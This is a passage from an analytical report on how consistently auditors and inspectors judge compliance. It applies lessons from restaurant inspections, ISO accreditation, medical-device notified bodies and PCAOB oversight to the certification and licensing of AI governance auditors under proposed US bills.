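*Making Street-Level Bureaucracy Work* (Ho and Elias, 2019) acknowledges that inspectors still differed substantially after the trial. So when the county introduced public restaurant ratings, it averaged four inspections for each rating and compared restaurants only with others in the same postcode area, where the same inspector usually works.

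Once restaurants had to display their ratings, inspectors cited fewer critical violations, but a separate team of inspectors, who reported nothing to the restaurants, found no appreciable change in the risks. Inspectors who have learned to agree may still become lenient when a bad result does the business more harm, and a developer refused an AI certificate could lose a large contract.

Peer review also worked less well at the US Patent and Trademark Office, where Ho and Ouellette (2020) tested a form of it in *Improving Scientific Judgments in Law and Government*. Examiners searched the scientific literature more and were less likely to grant a patent at the first decision, but the effects were much weaker and the costs much higher than earlier research had suggested. A governance audit is probably more like examining a patent than inspecting a kitchen, since auditors and patent examiners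 both have to read long technical documents.

### A new form and a meeting

The Dutch Health Care Inspectorate tested some of these measures separately. In *Experimental studies to improve the reliability and validity of regulatory judgments*, Tuijn, Van Den Bergh and colleagues (2014) examined a consensus meeting, at which inspectors try to agree on how to judge, and a revised form for inspectors to fill in, measuring both reliability and validity.

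The revised form improved neither, but the consensus meeting improved both. Having more inspectors per visit also improved both, although the researchers calculated this effect rather than testing it with larger teams. Tuijn concludes in *The quality of regulatory judgments of health care inspectors* that changing a form does not help unless inspectors are also trained to use it.

This is one revision of one form, so it doesn't prove that wording never matters. But in the SPICE trials, software assessors also agreed about as much on the standard's new draft as on the old one. Neither study suggests that redrafting is enough to resolve disagreement, though organisations that write AI governance criteria may be tempted to rely on it because it is cheaper than bringing auditors together.

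Even after the meeting, the validity coefficient was only 0.48. If this is an ordinary correlation, inspectors' judgements shared less than a quarter of their variation with the researchers' standard. Tuijn also found that inspectors tended to be too positive by the inspectorate's own standards, so a meeting could easily lead them to agree on a judgement that was too positive.

### Describing each grade

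Guidance for auditors often starts with an anchored rating scale, which describes the evidence required for each grade. Two recent proposals for AI show how specific these descriptions need to be.

*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposes seven criteria for judging a company's safety framework, including credibility, compliance and external scrutiny. The criteria have 21 indicators in total, and each criterion receives a grade from A to F. The grade descriptions are the same for every criterion. A framework with "minor" areas for improvement earns a B, and one with "notable" areas earns a C. Two graders could find the same weakness and disagree about which word fits. Alaga and colleagues warn that scores may be inconsistent and that the six grades may be hard to tell apart. They include sample grades for five unnamed frameworks, but these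 are only illustrations and provide no evidence that real graders would agree.

They suggest a Delphi study, in which graders score a framework separately, discuss their reasons at a workshop and then score it again. Anyone who ran one could measure agreement before and after the discussion.

The framework in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) rates an AI system on four levels, from "lagging" to "industry-leading", at each stage from the first idea to monitoring after release. It describes the levels separately for each item. On one item, a team is lagging if it has not considered how people do the task today or how the AI system will fit into their work. Two auditors should usually agree on that. The top two levels are harder to tell apart. Their descriptions are nearly identical, except that the lower one adds that there is "some room for improvement",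 for instance by asking additional people about existing practice, and an auditor can almost always think of someone else to ask.

Kim and colleagues have tested their framework more than most. Two of the researchers applied it to a tool for tagging business documents and to one for allocating housing assistance, and interviewed 11 people who had worked on or used them. The two found problems, including that the intended users of one product had never asked for it. The team also interviewed six experts, who mostly found the framework clear, although three thought errors could arise, partly because professionals judge inconsistently. The researchers call this evidence exploratory, and they didn't measure how often two assessors would give the same system the same grade.

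Experience with AGREE, an older rubric for judging the quality of clinical guidelines, suggests that such a measure could be disappointing. According to *Reliability and validity of the AGREE instrument used by physical therapists*, few single-assessor scores reached an intraclass correlation (ICC) of 0.75, the study's threshold for excellent reliability. Agreement on the overall verdict was low among generalist and specialist therapists and moderate among researchers.

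### Rules, examples and a record

Auditors need a decision rule, as well as a description of each grade, to settle how serious a fault is. A certification body might rule that releasing a change before approval is a major nonconformity if the change could affect which applicants the software rejects, and a minor one if it affects only how the screen looks. Two auditors who find the logistics company's late approval would then give it the same grade, as long as they agree about what the change did.

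Worked examples show how to apply a rule to difficult cases. King County held a session on a rule that lets kitchens keep perishable food out of the fridge or off the heat for up to four hours. The kitchen must meet five conditions, such as having written procedures and marking the food. Elias states how much discretion inspectors have on each condition and gives five cases with answers. In one, a school canteen fills an unrefrigerated salad bar at 11 a.m. and throws away the leftovers at noon, with its procedures posted on the wall. The canteen fails because the tinned beans started at room temperature instead of 41°F (5°C).

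In another case, a kitchen labels its cooked meat correctly but can't find its written procedures. The answer is that the inspector "could" pass the kitchen and ask for the procedures by the next visit, because no inspector has seen the kitchen use the rule before. Two inspectors might still reach different results, but they would know that the rule allows both. Auditors of AI systems often face the same question when a developer follows a sensible practice but has never written it down.

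Finally, auditors can keep a record of settled interpretations, with the date, question, answer and reason for each. If the two assessors of AI security controls settled their dispute over informal guidance and recorded the answer, a colleague who met the same problem a year later could use it. King County wrote similar standards for common violations that inspectors scored inconsistently. No trial has tested such a record on its own.

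### Rewriting "appropriate human oversight"

Suppose the logistics company must have "appropriate human oversight" of its CV software. Its recruiters read only the CVs that score above the cut-off, so nobody would notice if the software rejected good applicants. One auditor might be satisfied that a recruiter makes every hiring decision, while another might object that no recruiter sees the rejections. A certification body could replace the phrase with items like these:

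| Item | Evidence the auditor needs | If the company fails |
|---|---|---|
| A named manager can suspend the software | The written authority, and a demonstration on a test copy | Major |
| Recruiters can overrule any score | Two recruiters, whom the auditor chooses, each overrule a score on the test copy | Major |
| A recruiter reads 50 randomly chosen rejected CVs each month | The software's log of which CVs the recruiter opened, for three months that the auditor chooses | Major if a month is missing, minor if a review was late |
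| Recruiters know the software's main weaknesses | The same two recruiters each describe a kind of CV that it scores badly | Minor |

The second column specifies where auditors should look, which the original phrase did not. Auditors who follow it will open the log as well as read the policy. They may still sample different months or recruiters, so some disagreement remains.

The new items can also miss failures of oversight that an auditor working from the vague phrase could have taken into account. A recruiter who opens 50 rejected CVs and agrees with the software every time may have read them carefully or clicked through them in five minutes. If managers reward recruiters for speed, oversight may fail even though the company meets all four items.

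The number 50 is also arbitrary. If one in every hundred of the software's rejections is wrong, a random sample of 50 rejections has a 61% chance of containing no wrong ones. A larger sample would be better, but the certification body has to choose a number, and companies will then tend to review exactly that many. These items also wouldn't suit every system. Reading a monthly sample of past decisions is little use for overseeing software that dispatches ambulances.

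The certification body could add an open item to keep some of what the phrase covered. The auditor would write down any reason, with evidence, to believe that recruiters would not catch a bad rejection, and a second auditor would review it before the verdict. Auditors will probably agree less on this item than on the others, so the certification body should measure agreement on it separately.

### Does agreement come at the expense of what matters?

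Critics of checklists would expect the open item to disappear sooner or later, because it would lower the agreement figures. A certification body can raise agreement by dropping the questions that auditors disagree about, and in governance those may be the important ones. *Do Checklists Make a Difference?* (Ho, Sherman and Wyman, 2018) collects several versions of this objection. The legal scholar Lesley McAllister warned that people may apply a checklist mechanically and miss the real risk. One veteran food safety auditor estimated that about 70% of the items on food safety checklists were irrelevant to food safety.

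The first audits under the Digital Services Act, which mostly checked that a process for assessing risks existed, give the critics some support.

But auditors without a detailed list also leave out things that matter. Tuijn, Robben and colleagues (2011), in *Evaluating instruments for regulation of health care in the Netherlands*, found that when inspectors used a loosely structured form, the topics they discussed varied widely from visit to visit and did not always include indicators of potential risks in care.

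Agreement can also increase without a loss of accuracy. The Dutch consensus meeting improved both, and King County inspectors became more consistent while citing more violations. In both cases, people discussed the difficult items instead of deleting them.

A checklist alone may have little effect, good or bad. In 2005, King County revised its health code and put about half of the violations on a checklist, while inspectors still had to recall the rest. Ho, Sherman and Wyman examined 15 violations whose wording had not changed, in 95,087 inspections by 37 inspectors. They compared how often the same inspectors cited the same restaurants before and after the revision, and used the violations left off the checklist to account for other changes over time. The checklist had no appreciable effect, and the sample was large enough to rule out a moderate one. But inspectors' behaviour changed markedly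 when the department made a violation more prominent, even though the violation itself was the same.

Ho and colleagues conclude that checklists probably help by simplifying the rules and concentrating on the highest risks. This fits the later peer review trial, in which inspectors were more consistent on critical violations than on others. These findings support using a short list in AI audits that puts the requirements most closely tied to harm first, even if auditors initially disagree about some of them.

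The critics are still right that aiming for agreement alone is dangerous. A certification body can guard against that danger by also measuring how many known faults its auditors miss.

### A calibration exercise for AI auditors

Calibration means having auditors judge the same cases, compare their results and settle their differences. No published trial appears to have tested it on auditors of AI governance. A short course is unlikely to be enough to make auditors agree, since two of the *AIReg-Bench* assessors differed widely in strictness despite their training session.

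A certification body with 20 auditors could begin by writing six case files about invented AI developers. Each file would contain policies, minutes and logs, and colleagues with fixed instructions would play the developer's staff, so that auditors had to search for evidence as well as judge it. The writers would plant faults in the files, some obvious and others that an auditor would find only by comparing two records, such as the dates of an approval and a release. Some developers should deserve to pass, some should deserve to fail, and several should be borderline, so that auditors could err in either direction.

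Each auditor would judge three of the files and hand in the findings, with evidence for each, before talking to anyone. The certification body would then calculate agreement for each requirement and pick the few they disagreed on most. Ten auditors, chosen at random, would discuss these in small groups, with the most senior person speaking last. They would record each answer, the reason for it and how much discretion it leaves. The people who planted the faults would attend so that no group could settle on an answer that let a known fault through.

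All 20 auditors would then judge the other three files on their own. Auditors who have just discussed a case will agree about it, so only new cases can show whether they have learned anything that applies to other cases. Half of each group should start with one set of files and half with the other, in case one set is easier. The ten who had waited would have their discussion afterwards, as King County later brought its control group into peer review.

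The exercise would have worked if the calibrated auditors agreed more than the others on the new files and also missed fewer planted faults. If they agreed more but missed just as many, they would have learned to conform. With ten auditors in each group, the exercise could detect only a large effect, so several certification bodies would do better to run it together. They would also learn whether auditors from different bodies differ systematically.

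Auditors should receive private feedback on how strict they were compared with the agreed answers, not on how they ranked among their colleagues. Ho and Sherman report that ranking people against their peers has had mixed results, and in one trial it lowered the exam scores of trainee health workers. Comparing auditors with the agreed answers also stops a lenient group from treating its own average as correct.

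Invented files are tidier than real companies, so the certification body should add joint audits. One day a month, each auditor would accompany a colleague to a client, record findings separately and compare them with the colleague's afterwards. The client would have to consent to an extra person seeing its records. If joint audits took as much extra time as King County's routine programme, they would add 44 hours a year for each auditor, or 880 hours for all 20, less than half of one full-time job.

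The joint audits would have to continue. Ho and Sherman found that the effects of monitoring programmes often faded when managers lost interest, and auditors will keep meeting questions about new AI systems that the record doesn't cover. The certification body should also monitor its auditors when they work alone for a client that badly needs the certificate. If they record fewer major nonconformities on those audits than on the practice files or joint audits, the cause is probably not a misunderstanding of the criteria, and more calibration won't fix it.

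## Accreditation and oversight of AI auditors

A certification body that is lenient with a valuable client has little reason to correct itself, so an outside organisation has to check its work. For ISO certificates, accreditation bodies such as UKAS in the United Kingdom do this.

### From the standard to international recognition

A standard such as ISO/IEC 42001 sets out what a company must do. An auditor compares the company with the standard and recommends a result, and someone at the certification body who took no part in the audit decides. An accreditation body checks the certification body against ISO/IEC 17021-1, a standard for certifiers. Accreditation bodies from different countries evaluate one another, and those that pass agree to accept each other's accreditations, so a certificate from Brazil can count in Japan. The International Accreditation Forum ran this arrangement for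 decades and became part of a new organisation, the Global Accreditation Cooperation, in 2026.

| Check | Who does it | What they examine | Do they reach their own verdict on the company? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certification decision | A colleague of the auditor | The auditor's report and recommendation | Yes, but from the auditor's evidence |
| Witnessed audit | Accreditation assessors | How the auditors work at a client's site | Not normally |
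| File review | Accreditation assessors | Records of past audits, auditors' qualifications, time spent | No, though they may question a decision |
| Peer evaluation | Assessors from other accreditation bodies | The accreditation body's procedures and assessors | No |

If an accreditation body finds serious faults, it can require corrections and suspend or withdraw the accreditation. But in most fields accreditation is voluntary, so an unaccredited body can still sell certificates to companies whose customers don't know the difference.

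Suppose the logistics company's auditor reads the minutes of the AI risk committee but never opens the release log. The colleague who makes the decision sees a report with no nonconformities. An accreditation assessor who later reviews the file can confirm that the auditor had the right training, spent enough days on site and filled in every section. The peer evaluators can confirm that the assessor followed the accreditation body's rules. None of these reviewers learns about the late approval, because none of them has gone back to the company. Only an assessor who had watched the audit might have asked about the log.

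Assessors can watch only a few audits. If a certification body wrongly passes 10% of its clients and assessors watch two audits a year, there is an 81% chance that they see none of the wrongful passes. Auditors also know when an assessor is watching, and probably take more care.

Accreditation bodies could use the audits they already witness to measure how often their assessors agree with auditors. The assessor would write down a finding for each requirement before hearing the auditor's, and the accreditation body would compare the two. As in the SPICE trials, this would test only how the assessor and auditor judge the evidence. But it would produce agreement figures that hardly anyone now has, and would take perhaps an extra hour per audit.

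### What ISO/IEC 42006 demands

An AI management system, the subject of ISO/IEC 42001, consists of the policies, objectives and processes through which an organisation governs the AI it develops or uses. Certification bodies that audit such systems need to know about AI as well as auditing. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, therefore adds to the requirements in ISO/IEC 17021-1 (ISO, 2025). BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006* (2025), the British edition, links its specific competence criteria to the certification market being new.

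The impartiality rules in the final draft from ISO (2025) bar a certification body from advising its 42001 clients on management systems for AI, information security, data protection or risk management. It also may not carry out their internal audits, even if it calls them "inspections" or "assessments". Its staff may teach public courses if they stick to generic information, and may point out that something could be better if they don't recommend a specific solution. Some of the South African managers interviewed by Sepeng and colleagues saw nothing wrong with building a client's management system and then auditing it, which the ISO rules would forbid for AI.

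They don't change who pays. The logistics company would still choose its certification body, and could still replace it after a harsh audit.

The draft lists the subjects people need to know for each of three jobs: reviewing a client's application and choosing the audit team, auditing, and deciding whether to certify. An audit team needs to know every subject on the list, including AI techniques, legal obligations and the client's line of business, but its members can cover them jointly.

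However, the draft leaves each certification body to define how much its people must know. One body might want an auditor who has built a machine-learning system, while another might accept a short course. Both bodies might pass accreditation, because an assessor can check that each has criteria and applies them. If an auditor from each body looked at the training data for the logistics company's CV software, one might notice that it contains hardly any older applicants who got the job, while the other might check only that a data policy exists.

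The rules on audit time are mandatory too. The certification body starts from the number of people involved in the AI system's life cycle, then adjusts for other factors. Separate provisions cover remote audits, companies with several sites and the follow-up audits after certification. These rules should remove some of the differences in how much auditors examine, which were large in the hospital audits against ISO 9001. But two auditors with four days each may still spend them on different records.

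The draft's stated aims include consistency and reliability, and accreditation bodies can use it as a checklist for assessing certifiers. Its headings cover competence, planning, reports, decisions, appeals and complaints, but none covers measuring whether two auditors would agree.

### Notified bodies in the European Union

Under the EU AI Act, a national authority can designate an organisation to assess certain high-risk AI systems before they go on sale. The authority notifies the European Commission of its choice, so these organisations are called notified bodies. They must be independent of the companies they assess, and the authority can restrict, suspend or withdraw their designation.

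Most of the high-risk uses listed in the EU AI Act don't require assessment by a notified body. For example, a company that makes software for screening CVs assesses itself. The main exception is biometric systems, such as face recognition, where the developer needs a notified body unless it has fully applied the EU's official technical standards. For AI built into some regulated products, the body that already assesses the product also checks the AI requirements.

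These duties have not started, so there is no record yet of how consistently notified bodies apply the Act. Under the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, the rules for the listed high-risk uses apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028.

The Act makes it harder to shop for a lenient notified body. A developer must declare that it has not made the same application to another notified body, and a notified body that refuses an approval must tell the others. The logistics company, by contrast, can shop around for an ISO certificate. But if only one notified body ever assesses a system, regulators will have no second verdict to compare with the first unless they commission another assessment themselves.

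### What happened to medical devices

Notified bodies have approved medical devices in Europe since the 1990s, and in one well-known case a notified body passed a manufacturer that should have failed. In 2010, French authorities found that Poly Implant Prothèse had filled breast implants with industrial silicone unapproved for medical use. The German notified body TÜV Rheinland had repeatedly approved the company's quality system. The company knew when the auditors were coming and hid the evidence. Another auditor who came by appointment and read the same prepared records might well have reached the same verdict.

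The EU tightened its checks on notified bodies for medical devices in 2013. Until then, each country had assessed its own notified bodies, and some were thought to be more lenient than others. In the new joint assessments, experts from the Commission and other countries accompanied the national authority. The Commission also recommended that notified bodies make unannounced visits to manufacturers. Over the next few years, the number of notified bodies fell from around 80 to fewer than 60, as some gave up the work and others lost their designations.

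The timing suggests that outside experts found weaknesses that national authorities had missed or tolerated, but it doesn't show that the remaining bodies agreed more. Publicity about the scandal, the unannounced visits and preparations for a stricter law all came in the same period, and some small bodies may have left because the work had become too expensive. To show an effect on consistency, someone would have had to give the same device file to several notified bodies before and after 2013.

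In ISO certification, UNIDO's visits to certified firms and the interviews in South Africa also pointed to differences among accredited certifiers. Neither study compared them with unaccredited certifiers, so the accredited ones might still be more consistent. But accredited certifiers can clearly still differ widely, and no published trial appears to have tested how much accreditation reduces these differences.

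### Inspecting the accountants

The fullest public record of auditor oversight comes from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which the US Congress created in 2002 after a series of accounting scandals. Each year it inspects the largest firms that audit listed companies, and it inspects the rest at least once every three years. Its inspectors review the files from a sample of finished audits. The most serious result, a "Part I.A" finding, means that the firm had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion when it signed.

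This goes further than most accreditation checks, because the inspector independently judges whether the evidence was good enough. But the inspector doesn't repeat the audit. A company's accounts may be correct even if its auditor did too little work, so the deficiency rate doesn't measure how often auditors pass accounts that are wrong.

These are the rates for the Big Four firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC), from Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year* (2025) and, for the last year, Flook (2026), in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*:

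| Year of inspection | Audits with a Part I.A finding |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 12% |
| 2021 | 16% |
| 2022 | 26% |
| 2023 | 26% |
| 2024 | 20% |
| 2025 | 8% |

In 2025, Deloitte and EY each had a deficiency rate of 5%, PwC 9% and KPMG 13%. The two next-largest firms did much worse, with 34% at BDO and 33% at Grant Thornton. PCAOB's *Staff Update on 2024 Inspection Activities* (2025) gives a rate of 39% across all inspected firms for 2024, down from 46% the year before. Auditors of brokerage firms did worst, with faults in 66% of the audits inspectors selected in 2025, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026).

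Financial auditors have detailed standards, professional exams and a regulator that can punish them. If they still often sign opinions without enough evidence, auditors of AI systems are unlikely to do better in their first years.

### Better auditors or gentler inspectors?

The fall from 20% to 8% looks like a success for oversight. In *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026), the Center for Audit Quality, an audit industry group, interprets it as a sign that firms are fixing the problems inspectors found, but cautions that inspection findings are not a comprehensive assessment of a firm.

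CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) suggests that the results may also have improved because inspectors became more lenient or because the PCAOB's new board removed some of their findings. EY's rate of deficient audits fell from 28% to 5% in a single year, or from about 18 audits to three, based on 64 audits per firm. The post puts the odds of an improvement that large happening by chance at 1 in 6,000. If the earlier trend had continued, the Big Four's combined rate would have been between 14% and 17%. Meanwhile, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which supervises the PCAOB, had replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget and staff.

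The post suggests that PwC and EY may have challenged their draft reports, as a firm can do before the board issues the final version. Its main clue is the dates. The previous year's four reports all had the same date, but the new ones for Deloitte and KPMG are dated 21 May 2026, while PwC's is dated 12 June and EY's 22 July. Challenges would explain the delay, though the post concedes that this is speculation because the law keeps the process secret.

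The earlier figures weaken its case a little, because the Big Four's rate was 12% in 2020, which makes 8% less unusual than it looks beside 2023 and 2024. But the rate more than doubled between 2020 and 2022, and four large firms seem unlikely to have become twice as careless in two years. Some of that rise may have come from stricter inspectors. The poor results at BDO and Grant Thornton show that inspectors were still finding faults in 2025, but they don't rule out special treatment for the largest firms.

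The post's calculation rules out only chance. The deficiency rate depends on both the quality of the audits and the strictness of the inspectors. The PCAOB could separate the two by having its inspectors review old and new files with the dates removed. If files that failed in 2023 now passed, the inspectors would have become more lenient. If the old files still failed and the new ones passed, the auditors would have improved.

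Anyone who sets up a similar regulator for AI auditors would face the same problem and should keep a set of test files from the start. Publishing the inspectors' draft findings alongside the final ones would also help, because outsiders could see what the board removed.

### An auditor of auditors for frontier AI

Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit "auditor of auditors" modeled on the PCAOB. It could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and its standards would need government approval. It would stay outside government so that it could update its methods as quickly as the industry changes. But the PCAOB is also a non-profit, and its recent history shows that non-profit status doesn't protect a regulator from the government that appoints its board.

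They would also set up an accreditation programme with several tiers and endorsements for specialities, so that an organisation could qualify to assess information security, for example, without being an expert in everything else. They want AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to fund studies of audit quality and publish the results. Those studies could measure agreement between auditors, if the people who commission them ask for it.

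The four AI Assurance Levels describe how much an audit can establish, which is separate from the question of who is accredited to do it. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level, which matches the best of current practice, for frontier AI in general, and the second as a near-term goal for the leading developers. At the second level, auditors would see more confidential material and look at risks across the whole company.

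If one auditor has read only a developer's policies and another has interviewed staff and examined internal systems, they may well reach different verdicts, and labeling each report with its level would show readers why. But two auditors at the same level, with the same access, could still disagree about whether a safeguard is adequate. Nobody has yet published a comparison of two audits at the same level.

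The proposal also has to balance consistency against judgement. Auditors should follow a standard process, automated where possible, so that others can reproduce their results, but they should choose their own metrics and criteria instead of accepting the company's. EY's audit of Facebook, which used Meta's own definition of "timely", shows why this independence matters. If each auditor chose different metrics and criteria, though, two reports on the same developer might have little in common.

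An audit's conclusions should lapse when the assumptions behind them stop being true, for instance after a major change to the model. So if both reports list their assumptions, an auditor who finds a problem in June may not be contradicting one who found none in March.

*The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (Manheim et al., 2024) argues that writing more audit standards can do harm, because inconsistent standards multiply and people ignore them. It proposes a permanent board to develop audit methods and update them as AI changes. Such a board could settle disputed interpretations for every certification body. Without one, each body would keep its own record of settled questions, and a developer could choose the body whose answers it preferred. A board would make auditors more consistent only if they had to follow its decisions, so it would need something like an accreditation body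 to enforce them. If the board made a mistake, all the auditors could repeat it.

### Who would license the evaluators?

The United States has no federal licence for AI safety auditors, and audits may begin there before accreditation does. On 3 December 2026, six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX) agreed with the White House to hire external safety auditors by the end of the month, according to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (2026) and other reports. The accord behind the deadline is not binding, according to the Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026).

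The members of Congress who want to regulate frontier AI disagree about whether anyone should oversee its auditors. The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, would create two kinds of outside check. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, explains that a "large" developer, with at least $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in spending on AI development over three years, would need an independent audit every year. A "very large" developer, with at least $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in such spending, would also have to retain an independent verification organisation licensed by the Commerce Department, a requirement that would apply to only about five companies.

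In the July text from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), the annual auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with its own safety framework, while the licensed organisation assesses whether the framework and the company's practices are adequate to achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". Two auditors should agree more easily on whether a company did what it had promised than on what level of risk is acceptable, so the bill applies licensing to the assessment on which they are likely to disagree most. Licensing only restricts who may make that assessment, and the Commerce Department would have to define "acceptable" more closely before two licensed organisations could be expected to reach the same verdict.

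Several requirements would make disagreements between auditors easier to see. The annual auditor must describe its methods, name the people involved and disclose conflicts of interest, and the developer must publish the report with redactions. The licensed organisation must report at least every six months and record any limits on its access. It must send each report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer can't negotiate over the final version before the government sees it.

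The developer would pay the annual auditor but could not make the payment depend on the result. This rule forbids the most obvious form of pressure, but the developer could still hire a different auditor the following year.

A licence is also only as reliable as the office that issues it, and *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* criticises the July bill for doing little to establish that office. An office without enough staff would probably check applicants' paperwork but not their assessments.

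By early December, Congress had two more proposals and a revised FRONTIER Act to consider. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three. The revised FRONTIER Act and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act both rely on independent verification organisations. MONITOR would also require approval before a developer could release an advanced model, while FRONTIER sets no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would instead put government evaluators inside the companies and have the government set safety standards.

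Government evaluators would end auditor shopping, since companies couldn't choose their inspectors. But these evaluators might still disagree with one another. The inspectors of Florida's restaurants and England's hospitals worked for public agencies, and their judgments differed widely.

In a letter published by ARI (2026), a coalition that includes Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute asked the Senate for mandatory independent audits and government-set safety standards. States may act separately. Massachusetts is considering a bill under which independent evaluators would assess developers' models for catastrophic risks every four months, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*.

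### Anthropic's draft

In October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. It too would require independent evaluations, but with much weaker control over the evaluators. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and developers could pay them as long as the fee did not depend on the result, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). An evaluator who found an imminent risk of a listed catastrophe would have to report it within 72 hours of finishing the assessment.

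Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, objects that the bill would let evaluators certify themselves. They would need no licence and have no standards to meet, and the Commerce Department could never set any. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI predicted that auditors would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audit. Nat Purser of AVERI, where Brundage works, argued that a federal law overriding state safety laws should at least be able to evolve.

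The fee rule is almost the same as FRONTIER's, so the argument is mainly about the licence. Without a licence, a developer could replace a strict evaluator with any firm willing to register, and nobody could disqualify a firm that passed everyone. Licensing would let the government at least remove the worst firms. The experiment in Gujarat supports Bullock's prediction, but frontier developers attract more public attention than the factories there and may want an evaluator with a respected name.

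Anthropic defended the draft as a set of sensible policies. A spokesperson quoted by AFP in *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* (New Vision, 2026) said it would require developers to test their most powerful models, publish their findings and submit to independent evaluation. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company promised a revision after the criticism. Anthropic's head of federal affairs called the wording on state laws "not precise enough" and suggested that later proposals would address some of the other complaints, which does not commit the company to licensing evaluators.

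### Is it too early to accredit anyone?

The first objection to early accreditation is that there are hardly any auditors. The Washington Examiner opinion article *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* says that the strongest independent work comes from a few small organisations, such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which depend on whatever access developers will grant. If accreditation were expensive or slow, it could exclude the people who know most.

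This might happen unintentionally under ISO/IEC 42006, which requires a certification body to have insurance or other cover in proportion to its clients' turnover. The cover is a modest expense for a body whose clients are local software companies. It could be prohibitive for a small non-profit that wants to assess a developer with tens of billions of dollars in revenue, while a large accounting firm could probably afford it.

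Established firms might then dominate the market, as three accounting firms did in the first audits under the Digital Services Act. Firms that dominate a market early can also influence the rules for entering it. If a few large firms follow the same guidance, they might often reach the same verdict even when it is wrong.

Experts also disagree on how to audit AI systems. The Washington Examiner article concedes that nobody can say when a model has had enough testing to count as safe. A licensing office would have no settled standard for judging applicants' methods, and might approve a method that is out of date within a year.

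Supporters of licensing reply that this is a reason to license organisations instead of writing tests into law. King, in *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, praises the bill for leaving out detailed technical standards, so that verification can change with the technology. Fathom, which also supports the bill, expects competing organisations to improve their methods and wants the government to revoke the licences of those whose work proves inadequate.

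This answers the worry about outdated tests, but it makes consistency harder. If five organisations compete with five methods, a developer's result will depend partly on which one it hires, and the developer makes that choice. Revocation is also a slow remedy, because catastrophes are rare and a lenient organisation could pass unsafe companies for years before one exposed its mistakes. The government would need some other way to find out that an organisation's audits are unreliable.

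One proposed answer to the shortage of auditors is to let small specialists work without a full licence. Brundage and colleagues' endorsements would let them qualify in one area, and the July version of FRONTIER lets a licensed organisation subcontract part of an assessment while remaining responsible for all of it. With subcontracting, however, the licensed organisation still decides the verdict and may overrule the specialists.

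Waiting is also risky, because six companies are about to hire auditors, and customers and investors will probably rely on the results whether or not anyone has checked the auditors. An auditor can disclose its fees, stay out of consultancy, record what it was not allowed to see and publish its reasons even while experts disagree about how to test a model. The objections are much stronger against fixed requirements on competence and method, so a licence could start with rules on independence and disclosure, expire after two years and add technical requirements as evidence for them appears.

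A temporary licence could also require its holders to be compared with one another. With about five very large developers and two reports a year on each, FRONTIER would produce about ten assessments annually. If the Commerce Department paid a second licensed organisation to repeat four of them each year, with the same access and without seeing the first report, it would have eight pairs of assessments after two years. Eight pairs of overall verdicts are too few for a useful kappa, but if each assessment covered 40 requirements, there would be 320 pairs of findings. These would not be fully independent, since they come from only eight comparisons, but they would show which requirements the organisations read differently and whether one organisation was consistently more lenient.

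## How much agreement a safety decision needs

Repeat assessments would show the Commerce Department how often two licensed organisations disagree. The department would still have to decide how much disagreement to accept, which depends on the consequences of a wrong verdict. Nobody has measured the error rates of AI governance audits, so the following examples use assumed figures to show how errors combine.

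### One hundred systems

Suppose an auditor assesses 100 AI systems, 10 of which are deficient, meaning they don't meet the criteria. The auditor wrongly passes 20% of the deficient systems and wrongly fails 10% of the sound ones. Two deficient systems and 81 sound ones then pass, so about 2.4% of the systems that pass are deficient. Eight deficient systems and nine sound ones fail, so more than half of the systems that fail are sound.

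The 2.4% depends on what share of systems were deficient. With the same auditor, it would be 0.2% if one system in 100 were deficient, and 18% if half were.

Now suppose each company may try up to five auditors and keep the first pass. If the auditors' errors are independent, a deficient system has a 1 − 0.8⁵ = 67% chance of passing, and almost every sound system passes. About 7% of the systems that pass are then deficient, compared with 10% of all systems before auditing, so a certificate adds very little evidence that a system is sound.

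A company that knows the auditors' reputations needs fewer attempts to get a deficient system passed. If four auditors each wrongly pass 5% of deficient systems and a fifth wrongly passes 80%, the average is still 20%. But a company that goes straight to the fifth auditor has an 80% chance of a false pass on its first try.

American ethics boards, which review medical research before it starts, can reach opposite verdicts on the same plan. *Human Subjects Research* (Kutz, 2009) describes how investigators from GAO, the congressional audit office, made up a medical device and sent the same research plan to three boards. One board thought the plan "probably very safe" and approved it unanimously, without checking a false statement that the device already had regulatory clearance. The other two rejected it, and a member of one called it the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board". A real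 company could have started testing on people with the single approval. The investigators chose boards that asked for little paperwork, so the result doesn't show how often boards make mistakes, but a company looking for an easy approval might choose the same way.

### Requiring two passes

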